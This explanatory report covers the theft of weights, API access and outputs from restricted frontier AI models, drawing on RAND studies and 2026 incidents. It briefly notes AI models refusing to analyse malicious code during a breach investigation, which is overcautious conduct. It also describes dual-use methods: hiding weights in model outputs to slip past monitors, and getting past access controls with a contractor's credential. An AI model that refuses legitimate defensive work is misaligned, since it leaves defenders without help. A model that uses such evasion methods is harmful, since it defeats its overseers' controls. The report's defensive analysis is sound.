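# Theft and misuse of restricted frontier AI models, and the security burden on small organisations

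## What restricted models are and what can be stolen

A frontier model is an AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. Developers sell most frontier models to anyone who opens an account. They offer a few only to approved users, mainly because these models are so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that they could do serious damage if misused. A restricted model is either one of these or a version, with fewer safeguards, of a model the public can buy. The restriction works only as long as the developer and every cloud company, contractor and customer that stores the model or can log in to it keep other people out.

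### Weights, APIs and credentials

Training a model produces its weights, the numbers that together hold what the model has learned. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* puts their number in the billions. The American research organisation RAND (2024), in a study of how to protect weights, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The finished weights, however, are files measured in terabytes, which cost very little to copy. To use the copied files, a thief needs only computing power and the architecture, the plan of how the numbers fit together. RAND put the cost of computing power at less than half a cent per thousand tokens for the models of that time (a token is a piece of a word; three words make about four tokens). Many engineers have to know the architecture,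 so it is harder to keep secret than the weights, and a thief might work it out from the weights anyway.

Customers of a commercial frontier model normally don't receive its weights. Their software sends requests through an API (application programming interface) to a model running on someone else's servers and gets answers back. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) places the ways of sharing a model on a scale, from models that no outsider can use to models whose weights anyone may download. Restricted models fall in the middle of that scale, with API access only for customers the developer has approved.

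A credential is a password, key or token that proves to a system that the holder is allowed to use that system. For an API, it is usually a key, a long string of characters that the customer's software sends with each request. Unless there are further checks, the server checks only the key, so anyone with a copy can use the API as that customer.

### Why some models are not on general sale

The clearest example is Claude Mythos Preview, which the AI company Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 but did not put on general sale. Anthropic explained that skills like the model's would soon spread, possibly to people with no commitment to using them safely, and that the software industry needed time to prepare (quoted in Willison, 2026). It gave the model to a group of organisations that maintain widely used software, which were meant to find and repair their own flaws before attackers had a comparable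 tool. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners and mentions over 40 further organisations.

Independent testing supports the concern about Mythos, although OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called its promotion "fear-based marketing", as reported in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network in which an attacker must complete 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, and estimated that this would take a human about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model finished all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts, the first model to do so, and completed 22 on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6,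 averaged 16.

Ten attempts is a small sample, and the result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. The simulated network also had no active defenders, and actions that would have set off alarms carried no penalty. AISI therefore drew the limited conclusion that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended systems on its own once it had access to the network. That limit is less reassuring for a charity or a ten-person firm than for a bank.

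The spread that Anthropic predicted came quickly, at least among the leading developers. In tests that AISI reported in May, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the same network in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10, matching the April result. On 1 September OpenAI placed a later model, GPT-6 Astra, at the "Critical" level of its own scale for cyber risk, the first model it had put there. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that a model qualifies if, without human help, it can either build working attacks on previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. In OpenAI's expert-led tests, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. The rating is OpenAI's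 judgement of its own product, but it seems unlikely to be marketing, because the company's chief executive had mocked that kind of marketing in April.

Refusing to sell such a model to anyone would also keep it from defenders. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) points out that what helps a security team find and fix a flaw also helps an attacker exploit it. Anthropic and OpenAI have reached a similar compromise: they sell the model widely with its cyber skills mostly blocked, and unblock them for approved users. OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, at first limiting advanced cyber work to a small group of testers. Its *Safety overview* (2026) called Astra the most capable model the company had broadly deployed. Anthropic launched one model under two names. Fable 5 was for everyone, and passed queries on some risky topics to a weaker model. Mythos 5 had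 some of those safeguards lifted, for a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers. The November versions, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, also share one underlying model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

If the public and restricted versions are the same model, much of the restriction lies in the filters around the model and the permissions attached to each account. A thief who copied the weights behind Fable would also have the weights behind Mythos, so selling a guarded version to the public does not reduce the need to protect the weights.

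### Three kinds of loss

A thief can take a model's weights, use someone else's account, or take the model's outputs (the text and code it has produced). People tend to call the model "stolen" or "leaked" in all three cases, although the consequences differ a good deal.

| | Model weights | Use of an account | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can the thief do? | Run the model on any sufficiently powerful computers, and retrain it | Send requests as the customer, within the customer's permissions | Train another model to imitate the first, or act on what the outputs contain |
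| Do the developer's safeguards still apply? | No: filters stay behind on the developer's side, and retraining can remove the model's own refusals | Yes, but only those on the customer's account, which for a restricted model are fewer | Yes while the model is answering; no afterwards |
| Can the developer see the use? | No | Usually, though it is mixed in with the customer's own | Only requests to the model, not what happens to saved answers |
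| Can anyone cut it off? | No | Yes, by cancelling the credential or closing the account | Further outputs, yes; those already taken, no |
| Who pays? | The thief, for computing power | The account holder | The copier, for accounts or saved conversations and for training; the customer, if the thief takes finished work |

The safeguards row covers several layers of protection. OpenAI describes training that makes the model refuse harmful requests, classifiers (separate programs that check for misuse), and later review that detects abuse and acts against it. Only the first is in the weights. A thief who runs a copy elsewhere immediately escapes the other layers, and can then remove the first by training the model further on harmful examples. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers have done this with models whose weights are public. No one can recall a stolen copy, either. The loss of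 weights is therefore the worst of the three, though Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025.

A thief using a stolen account is more limited, because the model stays on servers that its developer or a cloud company controls. But the thief can do whatever the customer was allowed to do. On an ordinary account, the model blocks most cyber work, though imperfectly. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to talk Astra out of its restrictions, the model itself refused 91.5 per cent of requests, before the other layers of protection were applied. On an approved account, the developer has deliberately lifted some of the blocks.

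The terms of access also affect how much the developer can see. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* says that the company keeps prompts and answers for 30 days by default for safety monitoring. Some approved customers already had an agreement that Anthropic would retain nothing, and they may keep it for now. Anthropic plans to replace that exception with automated monitoring of records stored in the customer's own systems. Customers can reasonably want confidentiality, but this arrangement would make them partly responsible for keeping those records secure.

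The owner of a stolen account can face a large bill. AISI allowed each attempt on its simulated network up to 100 million tokens. Mythos Preview cost $25 per million tokens sent to the model and $125 per million tokens it wrote, so an attempt that used the whole allowance would have cost between $2,500 and $12,500 at list price. Symantec's researchers observed in Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026) that someone using a stolen key passes that cost to its owner, stays anonymous, and avoids having their own account banned. Cancelling the key ends that theft, but the thief may be able to get another login. Some sellers of stolen logins promise a free replacement if the developer blocks the first one, according to LB.ua's *FT* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Financial Times report.

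Outputs are valuable for two separate reasons. The first is distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs to copy its abilities. Developers do this legitimately with their own models. In September, the American agencies NSA, FBI and CISA warned of distillation of competitors' models without permission, in a notice covered by eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Copiers need not access the developer's servers themselves, because they can buy saved conversations from legitimate accounts, a trade described in Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

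The second reason applies only to models that find software flaws, whose output may be a list of ways into somebody's systems. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the first Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by June. According to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026), some participants reported at least 129,000 verified flaws of all kinds between April and July, and Anthropic has not published how many of these have been repaired. An attacker who obtained a list of unrepaired flaws would have much of what the restriction was meant to deny them, without using the model.

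### The chain of holders

The developer trains the model and stores the weights. Cloud hosts can also provide access to it. Glasswing participants could reach Mythos Preview through Anthropic's own API or through services run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but Anthropic's announcement doesn't specify who stores the weights on each route. In November Anthropic added access through Amazon's GovCloud for American public bodies whose security teams it had verified (Anthropic, *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden*, 2026). Contractors may work in a vendor environment, a computer system run by or for a developer's suppliers outside its core systems. A handful of unapproved users reportedly got into Mythos Preview on the day it was announced, partly through a contractor's access.

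Customers also have access, and their number has grown fast. Glasswing had roughly 50 partners in April and was adding about 150 more in June. Since then, other security teams have been able to apply through a separate access programme, which sets who may use a restricted model and on what terms. The security team at Interact Software, an intranet supplier, has been admitted. More than 1,500 organisations use the company's product, according to its announcement, *Interact joins Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program to strengthen enterprise intranet security* (2026). The company keeps its customers' data out of the testing, but any flaw the model finds in the product may affect all of them.

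Each customer then adds its own staff and software to the chain. David Lindner, chief information security officer at the firm Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people probably had access to Mythos Preview within the first 40 or so companies. His figure is only an experienced guess, but he is surely right that many people had access. One person with access can do a lot. The consultancy Booz Allen said a single analyst used the model to review eight live systems, spread over 138 code repositories, in 12 days. Software can also hold access. A company may set up a gateway, a program that stores the company's credential and forwards employees' requests. If the gateway accepts requests from the open internet, a thief can use the model without stealing the credential. Help Net Security reports that attackers scan for such gateways and for hastily built internal test systems.

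Customers who use a restricted model through an API never hold its weights, so they can lose only their access and their findings. In this report, a small organisation is a firm, charity, public body or software project with few or no full-time security staff. Its API key may unlock the same model as JPMorganChase's key, but far fewer people are protecting it. Yet Lindner also expected smaller companies to suffer disproportionately from AI-assisted attacks, so they perhaps have the most to gain from a model that finds their flaws first.

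## How model weights are stolen or leaked

Model weights can be stolen from developers, their cloud hosts and anyone else who has a copy, but not from API customers, who don't have one. In 2024, RAND set out the practical ways of taking a copy. Its researchers interviewed 32 people: 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies (eight of them in security), six security specialists from government, six from the security industry, four independent AI experts who had worked at frontier organisations, and two specialists in insider threats.

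*Securing AI Model Weights* lists 38 attack vectors, meaning methods that bring an attacker closer to the weights, and sorts them into nine categories. The list draws on interviews and published reports. The researchers normally included a method only if they found evidence that someone had used it successfully against a real computer system. They made exceptions for methods that most of the experts who commented thought new but likely, including several attacks specific to AI, and for a few advanced methods that several experts said states had used, though no public evidence existed.

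### Five classes of attacker

RAND grades attackers into five classes by operational capacity (OC), roughly a single operation's budget and the resources it starts with. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND follow-up on the theft of know-how, uses the same classes.

| Class | People and time | Budget | What they start with | Who might do this |
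|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited security skills, several days | Up to $1,000 | Nothing | Hobbyists |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Their own attack tools and servers | Lone professional hackers; strong groups making a low-priority attempt |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or one insider | Up to $1 million, and far less for an insider | Major attack infrastructure; for an insider, legitimate access | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
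| OC4 | 100 specialists, a year | Up to $10 million | State resources, such as legal cover and intercepted communications | Many intelligence agencies, in their standard operations |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | Infrastructure and access built up over decades | The most capable states, for a handful of top priorities |

The classes describe operations, so one organisation can appear in several rows. RAND estimates that the leading states can each mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but reserve OC5 operations for very few targets. RAND puts ten professional criminals and a single unhappy employee together in OC3 because a defender has to spend about as much to stop either, even though the measures only partly overlap.

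For each vector, RAND then estimated how likely one operation from each class would be to succeed, on a scale from 1 (low feasibility) to 5 (high). It assumed the victim was an average technology company with common security products. If a vector exists only to defeat a particular defence, such as tamper-resistant hardware, RAND assumed the victim had that defence too. An attack counts as a success if it directly helps the attacker get closer to the weights, even if several more steps remain.

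A score of 5 therefore does not mean that the company would lose its model, and a frontier developer ought to be a harder target than the average company. But each score covers only one attempt. If an operation had a 10 per cent chance of success, 20 independent attempts would have an 88 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

The scores are also less precise than a five-point scale suggests. Most of the experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, and some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers. RAND describes the results as a "center of mass" of opinion. It discarded claims that a class of attacker could not do something it had demonstrably done. The scores are probably more useful for ranking threats than as probabilities. Still, only eight vectors scored 1 for all three lower classes and more than 1 for states, so most of the other 30 must be open, at least in principle,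 to a criminal group or an employee.

### The nine categories

Fifteen of the vectors, in four categories, are ordinary forms of computer intrusion. An attacker may run unauthorised code on a machine, usually by exploiting a software flaw. The breach of LastPass, a password manager, began with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer. The software's maker had released a fix more than two years earlier, but the computer was still running the old version.

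Stealing credentials may not require a flaw. In 2012 hackers accessed Dropbox users' login details with a password that a Dropbox employee had also used on LinkedIn, which had suffered a leak. Other attackers target the access control system, which checks whether credentials are genuine. DigiNotar issued certificates that browsers use to recognise genuine websites. In 2011 intruders broke into it and produced false certificates, which exposed the Google accounts of hundreds of thousands of Iranians.

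RAND's fourth category covers ways around the security system, such as a forgotten backup or a wrong setting. In 2023 Microsoft accidentally published 38 terabytes of confidential data, including passwords and copies of employees' disks, because an access token covered more files than intended.

Five attack vectors are specific to AI. Some exploit flaws in the software that runs models, which RAND considers less secure than most software because developers have built it in a hurry. Others use the model's answers, each of which reveals a little about its weights. With ordinary API access, researchers recovered the embedding matrices of several OpenAI models, which turn tokens into numbers the model can process. These matrices are a small fraction of a model's weights, and RAND's experts disagreed about how hard it would be to recover the rest, with views ranging from very easy to obviously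 infeasible. RAND also includes distillation among these vectors, though it doesn't yield the weights themselves.

The remaining 18 vectors, nearly half the list, lie outside ordinary computer security. Three involve gaining unauthorised access to data or networks, for example by eavesdropping. The security company ESET counted 17 families of malicious software in 15 years that had used USB devices to get into networks with no internet connection, and suspected that states were behind all of them. One expert told RAND that classified networks of this kind had about 300 unintended contacts a year with the outside.

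Seven vectors involve physical access, from planting a device to seizing a building with soldiers. At the London office of Sumitomo Mitsui Bank, thieves posing as night cleaners attached keystroke recorders to computers, hoping to steal hundreds of millions of pounds. Three more vectors exploit the supply chain. Thieves stole the financial information of 110 million customers of the American retailer Target by breaking into its heating and ventilation contractor and using the contractor's connection to Target's network.

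The last category is human intelligence, which covers bribery, extortion and getting an agent hired. It overlaps with the others. Stuxnet, the attack on Iran's nuclear programme, reportedly required several front companies to get one mechanic into the Natanz plant, where he allegedly plugged in a USB device. RAND files this under physical access and suppliers, although the operation depended on someone the plant's staff would let in.

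RAND warns that strength in one category does not make up for weakness in another, and the nine cases support this. In five of them (LastPass, Dropbox, DigiNotar, Target and Stuxnet), the attackers started with something outside the victim's own systems. For a frontier developer, this could be a small supplier with no security staff.

### Agreement about insiders, disagreement about states

RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders are a serious risk and that developers should work hard to reduce it. An insider already has the access that an outsider can spend months trying to get. The threat is plausible as long as some employees can be bribed, threatened or angered, and it requires no secret technique. Insiders can also take part in several categories of attack, since an employee can copy a file, change a setting or let in a visitor.

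The 2026 follow-up, which drew on a workshop with 20 experts, had a similar finding. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that the participants rated human intelligence and other non-technical threats as highly feasible for all five classes of attacker, including amateurs. But the participants were judging the theft of know-how, which an employee can give away in conversation, unlike terabytes of weights.

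RAND's experts disagreed much more about what OC4 and OC5 operations can do. Some thought that the protections meant for criminals and insiders would also stop every state, while others thought that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation. They disagreed partly because academics seldom study the methods involved and few organisations use them. The national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. A security engineer at a company would have seen little of this evidence, and outsiders can't check it.

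Access to large numbers of zero-days, flaws that a product's maker doesn't yet know about, was especially contentious. Individual zero-days sell for between $10,000 and $2.5 million, but RAND argues that these prices overstate the cost of an attack that needs several, because a state that already has a stock of them pays very little extra to use one. A state can also build up its stock by law. China, for example, requires people who find flaws to tell the government before the product's maker. The size of the stock matters because defences that hold against an attacker with two zero-days may fail against one with fifty.

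The experts' uncertainty about attacks specific to AI was of another kind: most agreed that nobody yet knew how feasible they were.

RAND thinks its assessment is more likely to understate the threat than to overstate it, because attackers also have methods that defenders haven't discovered. Later publications remain pessimistic about stopping state attackers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research indicating that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls protecting weights from such attackers one of the hardest problems in AI security. Hardly anyone claims that developers have already solved the problem, and the dispute is mostly over how much protection helps.

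### Two leaks and no confirmed theft

In February 2023, Meta announced a language model called LLaMA and invited researchers to apply for the weights. CyberScoop reported that Meta decided on applications case by case. Within days, the full model was on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network, according to a letter from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*, 2023). A researcher who compared those files with Meta's official release told The Verge that they matched.

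The source of the leak is less certain. Meta refused to answer The Verge's questions about it. The company's statement in Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* did not deny the leak and conceded that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process". Analytics India Magazine reported that the leaker had left in the files a unique identifier meant for tracing leaks. This evidence suggests, but does not prove, that the leaker obtained the weights through Meta's application process, honestly or otherwise, rather than by breaking in.

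In the second leak, around 28 January 2024, an anonymous user posted an unfamiliar model on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. People who tried it found that it approached GPT-4, the leading model of the day, on at least one test. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French company Mistral, then wrote in a post that an "over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" had leaked it. VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* reproduces the post. Mensch described the model as an old one, built on Meta's Llama 2, that his company had distributed "quite openly".

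An employee of an approved recipient leaked the Mistral model, and an approved recipient probably leaked LLaMA. The LLaMA files carried an identifier from Meta, and the Mistral files carried a watermark. Such marks may help a developer identify who leaked a model, but they don't remove the files from circulation. Analytics India Magazine found LLaMA still available days later and saw no sign of action by Meta. Mensch apparently didn't ask for Mistral's files to be taken down, and only suggested that the poster credit the company.

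RAND counts these as at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identifies no confirmed public theft up to December 2025. The two accounts are compatible if theft means taking weights from a holder who tried to keep them, and a leak means that someone with permission to hold the weights passed them on. The report lists "theft or leakage" as two ways closed weights can get out, and its statement that there is no confirmed case covers only theft. A person who lied on Meta's application form would fall somewhere in between.

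The lack of known thefts is fairly good evidence that nobody has stolen a leading model and published it, because users would notice, as they did within days with Mistral's. It is weak evidence about theft by states, since a state that stole weights for its own use would have every reason to keep quiet, and the developer might not notice because it would still have its original files. RAND cites research in which the median zero-day vulnerability stayed undiscovered by outsiders for five years after its finder began keeping it secret. Intruders have got into companies that hold valuable models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, for example, mentions a breach of Microsoft's email systems.

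Both leaks began when a developer gave copies of its model to outsiders, which the developers of today's restricted models mostly avoid by offering an API. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal asked Meta whether it had considered offering one. The reports about unapproved users of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 concern use of the model, which Anthropic could cut off, unlike Meta and Mistral after their leaks. The LLaMA and Mistral leaks are therefore little evidence of how likely a break-in at Anthropic or OpenAI is, but they are a reason not to give weights to customers, especially customers with nobody to guard them.

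### Why size protects weights

A thief who wants to catch up with a frontier developer could steal its training techniques instead of its model weights, and techniques are far easier to smuggle out. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a new technique may help with every later model, but only if the thief has the computing power, data and engineers to use it. Stolen weights are useful immediately. A criminal group would therefore usually get more from weights, while a state with its own AI industry might prefer the technique.

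Weights run to terabytes, and an intruder who takes them over a network has to send all of that data out. The time this takes is the size of the files divided by the speed of the connection. For two terabytes, or two trillion bytes, it comes to:

| Speed of outgoing data | Time to send 2 terabytes |
|---|---|
| 100 megabytes a second | 5.6 hours |
| 1 megabyte a second | 23 days |
| 10 kilobytes a second | About 6 years |

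At the highest speed, the theft could be finished overnight. At the middle speed, it would take three weeks, giving a security team that long to notice. At the lowest speed, the model would probably be obsolete before the thief had all of it, and part of a model is worth far less than the whole.

These figures assume a single stream. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes an intruder who controls 10,000 servers and takes a ten-thousandth of the weights from each. If each server sent only 10 kilobytes a second, together they would send 100 megabytes a second, and the theft would take 5.6 hours instead of six years. A limit on each machine is therefore not enough, and the developer has to control the total amount of data leaving the data centre.

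Size also protects a model only against theft over a network. An insider may be able to copy the files onto a drive, and the people who leaked LLaMA and Mistral's model presumably already had the files. Size doesn't protect the key that decrypts a model, because the key is small. RAND reports that many experts doubt the faint electrical or radio signals given off by computers could ever carry a whole model to an eavesdropper, but they could carry the key. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) finds that thieves can make stolen copies much smaller, which weakens the protection that size provides.

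### Limiting and checking what leaves

One response is to cap the amount of data that can leave the servers holding the weights. RAND includes such a cap among the measures for its second-highest security level, and wants it built into hardware so that an intruder who controls the software can't lift it. Its experts argued heatedly about the idea. Some called it extremely useful and thought legitimate users would hardly notice it, while others thought it wouldn't work and would severely harm legitimate use.

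Who is right probably depends on how busy the model is. Ten kilobytes a second is enough for about 1,700 English words a second, shared among all users. A restricted model with a few dozen customers might manage with that, but a popular public service could not. Rinberg and colleagues note that companies serving models often move hundreds of gigabytes in and out of their data centres each day. In their example, a service with 1,000 gigabytes of traffic a day could lose a one-terabyte model in about a day without exceeding its normal volume. Even if a company like Anthropic tightly capped the servers that run Mythos, a thief could go after the copy behind Fable.

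Rinberg and colleagues therefore propose checking the content of the traffic as well as its volume, to catch an intruder who has taken over the servers and hides pieces of the weights inside ordinary-looking answers to users. Simple filters can catch long strings of digits or text that reads strangely, but a skilled intruder can avoid producing either.

The method relies on how language models generate text. At each step the model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one using a pseudo-random number generated from a starting value called a seed. Anyone who repeats the calculation with the same model, question and seed should get nearly the same answer, apart from occasional tokens that change because computers round numbers slightly differently.

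A separate group of servers, isolated from those that answer users, can repeat the calculation and estimate how likely an uncompromised server was to produce each token. To hide data, the intruder has to change some of the tokens, and most changes would stand out. The intruder can safely hide data only in the few tokens that might also differ between uncompromised servers. Checking takes less server time than answering because a model can process a finished text all at once, typically with three to ten times the throughput of writing it token by token.

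The team tested this on several openly available models with between 3 billion and 30 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). For the largest, a version of Alibaba's Qwen, the check cut the data an intruder could hide to less than 0.5 per cent of the original amount. That makes the theft more than 200 times slower, so the one-terabyte model in the example would take over 200 days to steal instead of about one. With the same traffic, a two-terabyte model would take more than 400 days.

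The rate of false alarms is unclear. The paper's summary gives it as below one in 100 and its introduction as one in 10,000, a difference that would greatly affect how many alarms staff had to investigate. The tests also used models much smaller than frontier models. The check covers only one route by which weights could leave, so it would not stop an employee from copying them onto a drive, and it fails if an intruder also takes over the checking servers. One of the five authors works at Anthropic, which suggests that developers take the idea seriously but doesn't show that any of them uses it.

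Rinberg and colleagues argue that a theft lasting months or years may leave the thief with a model no longer worth having. This is plausible commercially, since Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 within about seven months of announcing Mythos Preview. But a thief who received Mythos Preview 200 days late could still use it to find and exploit flaws in the small, weakly defended systems that worried AISI, wherever nobody had fixed those flaws in the meantime.

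## How access is stolen without the weights

An API key is one line of text that fits in a chat message or a screenshot, so none of the protections that rely on the size of the weights apply to it. A thief with a copy can start using the model within seconds, on servers that someone else pays for.

### Where credentials end up

An AI developer may issue an API key only once, but the customer soon copies it. A programmer pastes it into code, saves that code on a laptop and in a shared repository, and enters the key in other companies' tools so that those tools can use the model.

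People sometimes give keys away. In 2024 an employee of rabbit, which sells a pocket AI assistant, passed API keys to a self-described "hacktivist" group, according to TechRadar's *Rabbit reveals data breach was caused by employee leaking API keys*. Staff can also take keys with them when they leave, without meaning any harm. In Dark Reading's *Cybercrooks Scrape OpenAI API Keys to Pirate GPT-4*, from June 2023, Chris Anley of the security firm NCC Group put staff turnover in the technology industry at about 20 per cent a year. At that rate, if a company keeps its keys in its code, about a fifth of its developers leave with those keys every year.

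Keys leak through code repositories because programmers write them into a program, forget about them and publish the program. The security company GitGuardian told Dark Reading that more than 50,000 OpenAI keys were exposed on GitHub, a site for sharing code. One of its staff opened an account on Replit, a similar site, and found OpenAI keys in under two minutes. More recently, researchers at Truffle Security found 2,863 live Google keys online, as reported in The Daily Perspective's *Google's $82,000 Wake-Up Call* (2026).

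Malicious software can steal the passwords and tokens saved on a laptop. Around February 2026 an employee of Context.ai, which makes AI office tools, reportedly picked up such a program while downloading cheats for the game Roblox. According to Intelligibberish's *AI Security Roundup* (2026), which draws on an analysis by the security company Trend Micro (2026), the thieves used the stolen credentials to enter Context.ai's cloud account. There they found tokens that opened the Google account of an employee at Vercel, a web hosting company. From that account they reached Vercel's internal systems and obtained secrets by decrypting some customers' settings, where API keys are usually kept. Vercel disclosed the breach on 19 April and did not declare it closed until 16 October (Vercel, 2026).

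Third-party tools are attractive targets because one tool may hold the keys of many customers. In May 2026 intruders got into a cloud account at Braintrust, a start-up that helps companies monitor their AI systems. Braintrust told its customers to replace their keys, according to Paganini's *Braintrust security incident raises concerns over AI supply chain risks* (2026). Two months earlier, attackers had put malicious code into LiteLLM, a free software library that connects programs to AI models. The OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026) also reports 434,000 affected software pipelines, the automatic processes that build and test programs. An AI system wrote that summary, so its figures call for some caution.

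Contractors, the remaining group, need access to do their work, but the developer has less control over their staff and computers than over its own.

### The unapproved users of Mythos Preview

On 21 April 2026 Bloomberg reported that a handful of people in a private chat on Discord, a messaging service, had been using Claude Mythos Preview since 7 April, the day Anthropic announced it. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez's summary of the report, one member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group used that person's access and guessed where the model was from Anthropic's past practices, which it had learned about from data stolen from Mercor, an AI training start-up.

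*Anthropic Probes Alleged Unauthorized Access to AI Security Tool Mythos* (Underhill, 2026) reports that the group gave Bloomberg screenshots and live demonstrations as evidence. The group still had access at the time of the report and reportedly had not used the model for cyberattacks. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* adds that the members had given the model only simple tasks, such as creating websites, to avoid Anthropic's notice.

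Anthropic confirmed much less than this. It said it was "investigating a report claiming unauthorized access" through one of its vendor environments. On 22 April it said it had so far detected no breach outside the vendor environment and no compromise of its own systems, according to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*. Anthropic did not say how the group got in or what it had asked the model to do. The company has apparently never published the outcome of its investigation, so outsiders also don't know when it cut the group off.

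Shane Fry, chief technology officer of RunSafe Security, told Underhill that the group had reportedly gained access just by changing a model name. An API request normally specifies which model to use, so this would work if the server accepted the contractor's credential without checking which models it covered. This guess is consistent with Bloomberg's account, but Anthropic has not confirmed it.

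Raluca Saceanu, head of the security company SmartTech, said the incident was probably a misuse of access and not a classic hack, according to BBC reporting relayed by The Insider's *Anthropic расследует утечку доступа к своей закрытой сверхмощной ИИ-модели*. David Lindner of Contrast Security concluded that if a random online forum had got in, China must have done so already. He offered no evidence, and a foreign intelligence service might lack the contractor's access that one member of the group had.

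The criticism of Anthropic's monitoring is stronger. Jake Williams, a security specialist, argued in IANS's *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026) that failing to detect unauthorised use would be "wildly irresponsible" if the model were as dangerous as Anthropic implied. Two weeks of undetected use would support him, and Anthropic's reference to "a report" suggests that it learned of the problem from journalists. But a contractor's account used to build websites probably looks much like ordinary contractor activity, so monitoring designed to catch cyberattacks could easily miss it.

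Nobody has reported any damage from the group's use of Mythos. How the group found the model is more worrying. Tom's Hardware reports that the thieves who robbed Mercor got in through the LiteLLM compromise and took about four terabytes of data. If both accounts are right, malicious code in a free library in March helped strangers find Anthropic's most closely guarded model in April, without requiring a mistake by any of the company's Glasswing partners.

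### OpenCode Console

OpenCode lets programmers direct AI models to write code. Its Console service stores a team's API keys and uses them to forward the team's requests, so members never see the keys. This protects a team against careless members, but it puts many teams' keys in one place.

Intruders gained access to an OpenCode system on 16 October 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* quotes the email that OpenCode sent to affected customers the next day, which called it "a legacy system that we were in the process of decommissioning" and warned that saved keys for OpenAI, Anthropic and other providers might have leaked. OpenCode said publicly that the incident affected 1.4 per cent of Console users, all of whom had linked outside providers. The number of people affected is unclear. The company's founder claimed about 13 million monthly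 users in July, but that figure covers OpenCode as a whole, and the breach did not affect the OpenCode program itself.

Some customers noticed the theft through spending alerts, and others through charges of hundreds of dollars or, in several cases, more than $1,000. Anthropic and Google blocked keys they thought were stolen, while OpenAI worked with OpenCode to return used credits to customers, according to UA.News' *Incident at OpenCode Console affected 1.4% of users*, which relays reporting by TechCrunch. OpenCode said it was still arranging refunds. Its investigation was slow until OpenAI admitted it to an access programme for defenders, because the AI models it had been using refused to analyse some of the malicious code. By 20 October OpenCode had not disclosed how the attackers got in, according to Global Security Mag's *OpenCode breach exposes AI credentials, triggers unauthorized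 charges* (2026).

The main dispute is about motive. OpenCode called the incident part of "a large-scale distillation attack", which would mean the thieves wanted the models' outputs. Stolen keys would suit that purpose, since the victims pay for the outputs and the requests come from many unrelated accounts. But OpenCode did not explain why it thought so, and some of the experts TechCrunch consulted said nobody had proved it. Thieves who resold the keys would have caused the same charges. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can judge this better than OpenCode, because their records may show what the thieves asked for. Until one of them publishes evidence, distillation is a plausible guess.

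### Fireworks AI and its customers

Fireworks AI runs openly available models for other companies. It has more than 10,000 customers and 304 employees, according to a profile written for an investment firm (Bordeaux, 2026). The company suffered two breaches in October 2026. Neither involved a restricted model, but they show that a breach at one company can cause losses well beyond it.

Fireworks discovered the earlier breach on 6 October. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks*, relaying Bloomberg, says the intruders had used the company's internal credentials to get into customer accounts. Greig (2026) reports in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that they took billing information and secrets, which include API keys. Fireworks blamed a well-known, financially motivated criminal group.
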